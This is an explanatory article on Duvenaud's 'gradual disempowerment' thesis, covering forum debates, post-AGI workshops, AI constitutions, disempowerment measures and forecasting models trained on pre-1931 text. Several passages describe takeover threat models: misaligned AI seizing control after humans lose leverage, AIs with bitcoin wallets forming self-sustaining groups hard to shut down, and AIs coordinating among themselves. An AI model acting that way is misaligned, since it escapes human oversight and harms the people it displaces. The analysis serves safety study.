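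He fears all this would weaken liberalism, by which he means letting other people choose their own religion, get rich and live as they like. Europeans came to accept this partly because their religious wars had been so destructive. Liberalism also works because one person's success usually doesn't hurt anyone else. If everyone depended on the same pot of resources, people would have a reason to argue that their neighbours' way of life deserved less support, and the government would have to take sides. Duvenaud calls himself "a huge liberalism enjoyer" and says it would be a tragedy if his interview persuaded people that they were already in a zero-sum fight.

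The contest could also cost people their political freedoms. Governments can tolerate roadblocks and other civil disobedience today because most people have to go to work. Duvenaud thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people would be losing power just when they had more time and better tools for making trouble. Duvenaud replied that their effectiveness as activists would provoke the crackdown, and that the government would no longer have an economic reason to let them move about freely. This half of the argument is more speculative, since many retired people already have time to block roads but few do.

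### Would people's own AIs protect them?

In the forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people with loyal and capable AIs could simply ask whether they were about to lose their power and how to keep it. He doubted that the paper's scenario was plausible if developers could align each AI with its user at little extra cost.

Greenblatt argues that shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their power, so even without cooperating, they would ask their AIs about any new arrangement and reject one that threatened it. He also appeals to what alignment researchers call strategy-stealing, the idea that people with equally good AIs can copy whatever works for their rivals.

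Another commenter complained that Greenblatt's comment was too popular for something written without a close reading of the paper. Duvenaud disagreed, writing that Greenblatt had "raised an obvious objection that we didn't directly address in the paper". He accepted that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough.

His main reply was that coordination might be too difficult, in which case "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". He imagined several local powers in an arms race, each with its own AGI diplomats. The powers might negotiate an end to the arms race, or they might rush to make binding threats while the weaker ones refused a complicated settlement for fear of losing out later. He considered it an open question whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together".

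The AI companies are Duvenaud's best real example. He told 80,000 Hours that the leaders of the labs became convinced that AI was an existential risk and concluded that they could only matter by joining the race. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI exist separately, he said, because their founders failed to get along on this issue. The founders didn't have superhuman advisers, but they were already aware of the risk.

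Later in the thread, Greenblatt and another participant disagreed about whether keeping humans in charge would cause a one-time loss or a continuing one. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and one of them doubles its resources every year. If the other loses 10% at the start but then grows just as fast, it keeps about 47% of the total indefinitely. If it instead grows by only 90% a year because its people insist on checking decisions, its share falls to about 26% after 20 years and 7% after 50. Greenblatt expected something more like the one-time loss. Nobody in the thread had evidence to settle this.

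Greenblatt expects some humans to stay in control, but wrote that the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring. Even if he is right, the people who keep their power may be very few. Davidson's response to the paper, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly holds that the most convincing versions of the scenario involve either misaligned AI or a concentration of power. These are serious objections to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but they are much less reassuring for ordinary citizens whose governments no longer need them.

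Duvenaud's other reply is that he doubts governments would let citizens have fully loyal AIs. He expects restrictions to go beyond those everyone agrees on, such as not helping a terrorist build a bomb, and to leave ordinary people with "the hobbled civilian versions". One participant in the thread imagined such an assistant politely confirming that its user was losing power, explaining that the law didn't allow it to help, and offering mental health advice instead. This reply is stronger than the one about coordination, because it assumes only that governments will act as they often have towards people who organise against them.

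### Who writes an AI's principles?

An AI constitution is the written principles that a developer trains an AI to follow. Anthropic uses the term, and OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Developers can also steer a model with a system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's first message. Duvenaud thinks control over these texts will become one of the most important things in politics. In August 2025 he cited a recent US executive order against "woke AI" as a sign that people had begun to notice this.

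Duvenaud expects politicians to handle AI constitutions badly at first. A politician could promise to add a line telling the AI to put a favoured group first, instead of passing a complicated subsidy for that group. In the forum discussion, he described a government that uses a slightly superhuman AGI internally while factions compete to edit its constitution. The AGI ends up with muddled instructions and a focus on the growth of "some particular power structure", and everyone else permanently loses influence, even if nobody planned it.

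Wiblin mentioned the proposal that AIs should at least obey the law and refuse to help anyone break it. Duvenaud replied that people would then fight over the laws, including which groups the AI could help them organise with or against. He wants governments to treat the documents that govern AI behaviour as seriously as national constitutions. National constitutions are deliberately hard to change, but Wiblin pointed out that developers change system prompts all the time.

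Duvenaud is therefore enthusiastic about open models, which people can download and run themselves. He thinks physical ownership may be the only way most people get an AI that is truly loyal to them. Countries might also compete to offer freer models, as Ireland competes with low corporate taxes. But he suspects that even a future Ireland would give its models an instruction like "Don't conspire against Ireland".

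Owning a model would make it loyal but not powerful, because a citizen's copy would run on whatever hardware they could afford, while the government would have its own data centres. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon could also use an open model. Duvenaud says he is "very worried" about this, and expects it to give governments a good reason to impose controls, which will still go too far. He would be "over the moon" if somebody found a way to block terrorism and destructive power grabs while leaving open models otherwise free to serve their users. He doesn't expect people to manage this balance well, which he says is probably the main reason for his pessimism.

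### How a slow loss could become a fast one

Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose some of their influence and then face a coup or a takeover by misaligned AI, which the earlier loss makes easier. If somebody announces on the radio today that they are the new president, people can call a soldier they know to find out whether it's true. They couldn't do that once machines had replaced the soldiers. Even the small loyal forces that Hariri and Wingender describe consist of people who might change sides, and an automated army would remove that check too.

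The line between the two stages may be unclear at the time. Duvenaud has written that the more slowly things change, the harder it is to tell a selfish power grab from an effort to grow fast enough to survive. He asked whether starting a company or a political party counts as a power grab. Citizens might notice the coup but miss the decisions that made it possible, such as replacing a unit of soldiers or giving a few officials control of the system that commands the machines. Wiblin said that many protections against AI-assisted coups are available, but it isn't obvious anyone will put much effort into them. He added that a successful coup could be very difficult to undo.

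## The search for a stable good outcome: workshops, measurements and forecasts

A post-AGI equilibrium is a state of society after AGI that would last because no powerful party gains by upsetting it. A good one has to suit people and withstand competition. For example, an agreement among all countries to reserve land and energy for human beings would not last if a country could grow faster than the rest by breaking it. Even small differences in growth add up. A group that starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows 3% a year, while everyone else grows 2%, owns half after about 470 years.

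Wiblin thought this might be the trickiest of several requirements. People would also have to avoid losing control early, mistreating machines that can suffer, fighting wasteful wars and making today's moral mistakes permanent. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that humanity has been living in "easy mode". People never really steered their civilisation, but it needed them to function, so it mostly turned out acceptably for them.

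### Three workshops

Duvenaud and his colleagues organised a series of workshops to look for a stable good outcome. The first took place on 14 July 2025, alongside the machine learning conference ICML. Its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), asked which good equilibria are stable, "if any".

The second workshop was held in San Diego on 3 December 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025) asked participants to assume that advanced AI will transform society and that people will be able to control or align it. This set aside takeover by misaligned AI, so participants could concentrate on what might still go wrong.

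The organisers scheduled a third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. The speakers announced in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) included Paul Christiano, with a talk titled "A typical, reasonably-good future", and Andrew Critch, with "Schelling Goodness". Both men's earlier scenarios had anticipated Duvenaud's argument. David Krueger, one of Duvenaud's co-authors, was to speak on how a pause in AGI development would work. The titles suggest that the organisers wanted more detail about what a good outcome would look like and how to get there.

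### Can good values compete?

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the first keynote in July 2025. In a longer version of the talk, he accepts that human labour won't be able to compete with advanced AI in the long run, but thinks human values still might (Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*). When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's strength serves the parents' love. AIs could likewise do all the work and fight all the battles on people's behalf.

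Whether this is enough depends on the rivals. Both sides in an arms race can gain from a deal, and Carlsmith is optimistic that people can avoid many such contests by coordinating. He worries more about rivals with no interest in a deal, such as "locusts", agents that want only to spread and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. At close to the speed of light, a 1% gain in speed would get it to a galaxy 2.5 million light years away about 25,000 years before a rival that had kept some resources to live on.

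This is a problem for Greenblatt's appeal to strategy-stealing, because people could copy the locusts only by burning the resources they wanted to use for something else. Carlsmith also gives less exotic examples: a group that refuses to lie or exploit anyone, or that has to protect fragile human bodies, has constraints that its rivals don't face.

The standard remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful, which might mean limits on reproduction, space settlement or technical progress. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. A government with that much control could become totalitarian, or end experiment and discovery. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such control.

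How much they would require depends partly on whether territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, which nobody knows. If it is, slower groups could keep whatever territory they reached. Carlsmith also concedes that locusts would probably have to be very intelligent and might be conscious, so their world might not be worthless. One reader replying to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value, but wanted serious safeguards if defence was not easy enough.

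Wiblin found it hard to see how anything with such strange values would become influential. Duvenaud replied that human societies that were good at spreading came to dominate more sedentary ones. But those societies also wanted other things, and had to feed and satisfy the people who did the spreading. The example makes a tendency towards locusts plausible, but it doesn't show that competition would remove everything else.

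### Would powerful beings have a reason to be kind?

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed that future beings will differ enormously in power and intelligence. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he proposed that people aim for "healthy asymmetric" relationships, like those between parents and children. Duvenaud understood him to mean that people formed most of their moral intuitions among rough equals, so they will have to adapt those intuitions.

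An audience member asked how to get such love and care started. According to Schaeffer's notes, Ngo answered that an earlier version of his idea was an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents mattered. He said that combining this with modern egalitarianism was new and that much work remained.

Parenthood is an attractive model for relations between AI and people, who will be the weaker party, but parental care evolved for reasons that may not apply to AI. Parents who neglected their children tended to leave fewer descendants. An AI that spent resources on people wouldn't obviously gain anything comparable.

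In his December keynote, *When does competition lead to recognisable values* (2025), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra gave a reason why competition might favour kindness anyway. He argues that harsh competition produced human values in the first place. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who don't, but it has to stop its members from cheating, and kindness, honour and justice help it do that. Competition also needn't end with a single winner. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which helps to explain why the ocean contains many kinds of plankton. Trillions of competing AIs might develop similar variety, and values similar to ours.

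Millidge says this would happen only under certain conditions. People follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because they can't work out in every case whether stealing would benefit them. AIs might be able to work this out. They might also read one another's minds and so not need trust, or merge instead of trading.

Readers of the transcript raised a more basic problem, that AIs could be loyal and affectionate towards one another and still leave people out. One pointed out that humans have cooperated with others of similar power, but their treatment of other animals "is not encouraging". Another distinguished caring about a friend from cooperating, since someone who cooperates only while it benefits them will betray an ally when circumstances change. Someone who appears to be Millidge replied, granting that the cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans".

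Millidge gives a fairly good reason to expect some form of kindness to survive without the protection that Duvenaud thinks uncompetitive values need. But that kindness might not help people who have nothing to offer in return.

### One proposal, but no plan

At the first workshop, Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed flooding the internet with high-quality examples of AIs doing valuable work and acting on good values. Anyone who later collected web text to train a model would include these examples, so the model would behave better by default and it would be harder to make it behave badly. Duvenaud compares the examples to moral fables for children.

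Sydney's character spread to later models, which suggests that text about AI can influence how AI behaves. But a developer who wanted different behavior could train the model further, and even perfectly behaved AIs wouldn't remove the competitive pressure that worries Duvenaud. He told 80,000 Hours that the proposal didn't fully address any problem, but he was pleased with it because it suggested that people could make some progress by thinking hard about concrete questions.

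In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He didn't think people were obviously doomed, but it still seemed that the best plan was to ask AI what to do and "hope property rights hold". He wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones.

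Raymond Douglas, another co-author and organiser, was slightly more encouraged after the second workshop. He thought that nobody had good answers yet, but that participants were starting to agree on useful ways to approach the question. He also noticed people became less pessimistic when they saw others working hard on the problem, and more pessimistic when they thought about it themselves. Another attendee felt participants had fairly little specific discussion of economics and politics, mostly because it isn't anyone's job to think about them.

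One of Douglas's takeaways, credited to Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, was that a proper global UBI is enormously expensive. For illustration, paying everyone on Earth $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, or roughly a quarter of the world's output. A critic objected that AI would create so much wealth that a small share of it would be enough. In an economy ten times larger, the same payment would take only about 2.5% of output. Douglas accepted that the share might be small in future but worried about the period before then. Setting up the payments in advance might be very hard, and by the time the money existed, the people who needed it might not have much leverage.

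### Influence now, coordination later

Duvenaud also sees timing as central to the problem. People today have a lot of influence and institutions that mostly serve them, but they aren't very good at coordinating. He expects coordination to become easier as human influence declines. If coordination improves soon enough, people can help decide the terms. Otherwise, machines may outcompete people and then coordinate among themselves.

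Wiblin described a way AI could help, which he had discussed with the researcher Carl Shulman. The United States and China could agree on a treaty, inspect an AI to make sure it had no hidden loyalties, and then give it enough military power to enforce the treaty on both of them. The treaty could hold even if one country later became much stronger than the other.

Duvenaud suspects that the only stable good outcomes involve some kind of strong global coordination. He also finds this "very scary", because a mistake could become permanent. An AI that could enforce protections for people indefinitely could also enforce a bad set of values for just as long.

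Coordination tools could also backfire before anyone signed a treaty, because AIs may be better than people at using them. Duvenaud expects that at least once a month, somebody will give an AI a bitcoin wallet and tell it to make money. If such AIs could coordinate, they might form self-sustaining groups that would be very hard to shut down. He would probably still want people to develop coordination tools faster.

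Another option is to delay AGI while people still have influence. Duvenaud says he would support this if everyone else agreed, but he doesn't think it is very feasible. He expects that a delay would move most private work into government programmes, which he also fears, so he considers it barely worthwhile. He also doesn't expect a disaster to unite people behind a delay. After COVID, he says, half of people thought public health officials hadn't gone far enough and half thought they had overreacted.

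Duvenaud and Wiblin disagree about whether coordination or competition is likely to win in the end. Duvenaud leans towards competition, because every empire that tried to lock in its values has failed. Even the human body gets cancer, despite having an immune system to police its own cells. Wiblin expects one group to take over or several to negotiate a division of resources. He points out that the number of independent political units has fallen as travel and communication have improved.

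Millidge's talk gives a reason to doubt Duvenaud's evidence from empires. A pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself instead. Copies in distant star systems might diverge because messages would take years to arrive, but delays wouldn't be much of an obstacle on Earth. Duvenaud says that his intuitions here are very weak and that nobody should take his answer very seriously.

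### What Duvenaud counts as doom

When Wiblin asked for separate probabilities of sudden and gradual disempowerment, Duvenaud gave a single estimate of 70% to 80% for "doom", which he defined as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed by 2100. People might not literally be dead in that world, but someone might, for example, have forced them to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. The estimate covers every route to such a world, so it isn't his probability of gradual disempowerment alone.

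Duvenaud would put the probability at only 5% to 10% if he thought a flourishing competitive future was good even without humans. Most of that would be the risk of a permanent world power with bad values. His predictions are the same in both cases. The gap of 60 to 75 percentage points comes from how he values the outcomes, so someone could accept all his predictions and still be far less pessimistic.

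Duvenaud is a moral anti-realist: he doesn't think there are moral facts independent of what anyone cares about. He calls himself "very parochial" for counting the death of his family and most of humanity as close to doom, even if interesting beings replaced them. He says he at first didn't much mind who might run the Earth in a thousand years. Then he thought of his children and their descendants, and asked on which day somebody would kill or replace them.

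Duvenaud expects AI to make most decisions in a good future, as long as people would approve of the results if asked. He still wants human values to last, though probably in a broad form that leaves out short-term details.

Duvenaud calls a common objection to locking in our values a "moral optical illusion". The objection is that we would regret it if people a thousand years ago had locked in their values, so future beings would regret it if we locked in ours. The past looks worse by today's standards the further back we go, but if values keep changing, the future will also look worse to us the further it moves from those standards.

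This reply is less convincing to a moral realist. Wiblin compared morality to science, where locking in the beliefs of the year 1000 would have preserved many errors. Duvenaud answered that AIs produced by competition would care about growth by default, whether or not there are moral facts. That gives realists a good reason to distrust competition, but not a reason to lock in human values, which they may think are still partly mistaken.

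Realists can't just count on people to find the right values either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether people will come to want what is best, even where it differs from what they now believe. It argues that neither current moral agreement nor past moral progress is grounds for optimism.

Wiblin raised another objection: someone who believes that AIs will have wellbeing, and that people will go on exploiting them indefinitely, might want AIs to take control. Duvenaud replied that AIs under competitive pressure might create AIs of their own and treat them as slaves. This is a good argument against assuming that a takeover would end the exploitation. It doesn't show that AIs would be better off under people, since Duvenaud says people have strong incentives not to ask a useful machine whether it is suffering.

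### Measuring a loss of influence

In August 2025, Duvenaud said that Deger Turan, Kulveit and others were working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Turan is a co-author of the original paper and runs the forecasting platform Metaculus. The index would turn the argument into specific questions, so that experts and experienced forecasters could disagree without writing their own papers.

It is hard to find questions whose answers would clearly show whether people are losing power. Duvenaud once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, but a sharp fall could mean either that people had become isolated and were living in virtual reality or that public health had improved. Politicians who rely on AI advice might represent voters better for years before they stop making real decisions. Duvenaud compares this to a turkey that takes each meal as more evidence that the farmer is on its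 side.

Even the share of national income that goes to human beings could be a misleading measure. If benefits depended on being human, AI-human hybrids would have a strong incentive to claim to be human. The official human share might then rise while people as we know them received less. Society might also have good reasons to count the hybrids as human.

Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, a project with the watchdog group Bright Line Watch, covers a more manageable subject than disempowerment. Its questions include whether officials will face contempt proceedings, which forecasters can later check against court records. A disempowerment index would also need a way to tell whether a group wanted something and couldn't get it. Duvenaud thinks defining this is one of the main obstacles.

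### Testing forecasts on the past

Duvenaud is also working on language models trained only on old text. Researchers could train a model on text written up to 1930 and measure the probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940. They could adjust their forecasting method until it predicted past events well, then use the same method with a current model to forecast events in 2035.

He prefers headlines to yes-or-no questions because a question can hint at its answer. Nobody today would ask about a Lithuanian invasion of Canada, so if a visitor from the future asked about one, we would suspect that one was coming. But a model that understands an event well might still score badly on headlines because it failed to guess a president's new nickname.

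Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from English-language books, newspapers, patents and other sources published before 1931. They then measured how well it predicted the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the decline levelled off.

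This is a reasonable first check that the model has less information about later events. It isn't yet evidence that the model can forecast, because unfamiliar names and changes in language would also make later descriptions more surprising.

The biggest technical problem is contamination. If later information gets into the training text, a model can appear to predict an event that the text already described. This may happen because a library recorded the wrong date for a book or a modern editor added an introduction. Levine and colleagues built a filter to detect such documents, but an earlier version of the model contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The released model contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

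Cleaning up the text can make this worse. Ordinary software for converting scanned pages into text makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple corrections raise this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to help train the conversational version, which brought in modern habits. An earlier version spoke in listicles after this training.

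In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that they could eventually collect enough old text to match the original ChatGPT. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, hoped they would also publish the training data, since it is out of copyright. That would let other researchers check the data for leaks.

Wiblin doubted that success on past data would carry over to a time of faster change, and Duvenaud agreed that the future will be harder to predict. These models can also learn only from a period when people's work was indispensable, so a method that correctly anticipated the 1940s might still be wrong about a society that no longer needed workers or soldiers.

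Duvenaud most wants forecasts of what would happen if governments adopted a particular policy or agreed to coordinate. He thinks such forecasts could help leaders justify action that requires sacrifices, especially if rivals trusted the same models. But historical records contain only the results of the choices people made. If governments signed a treaty, researchers could check a prediction that it would fail, but they could not directly check what would have happened if those governments had refused.
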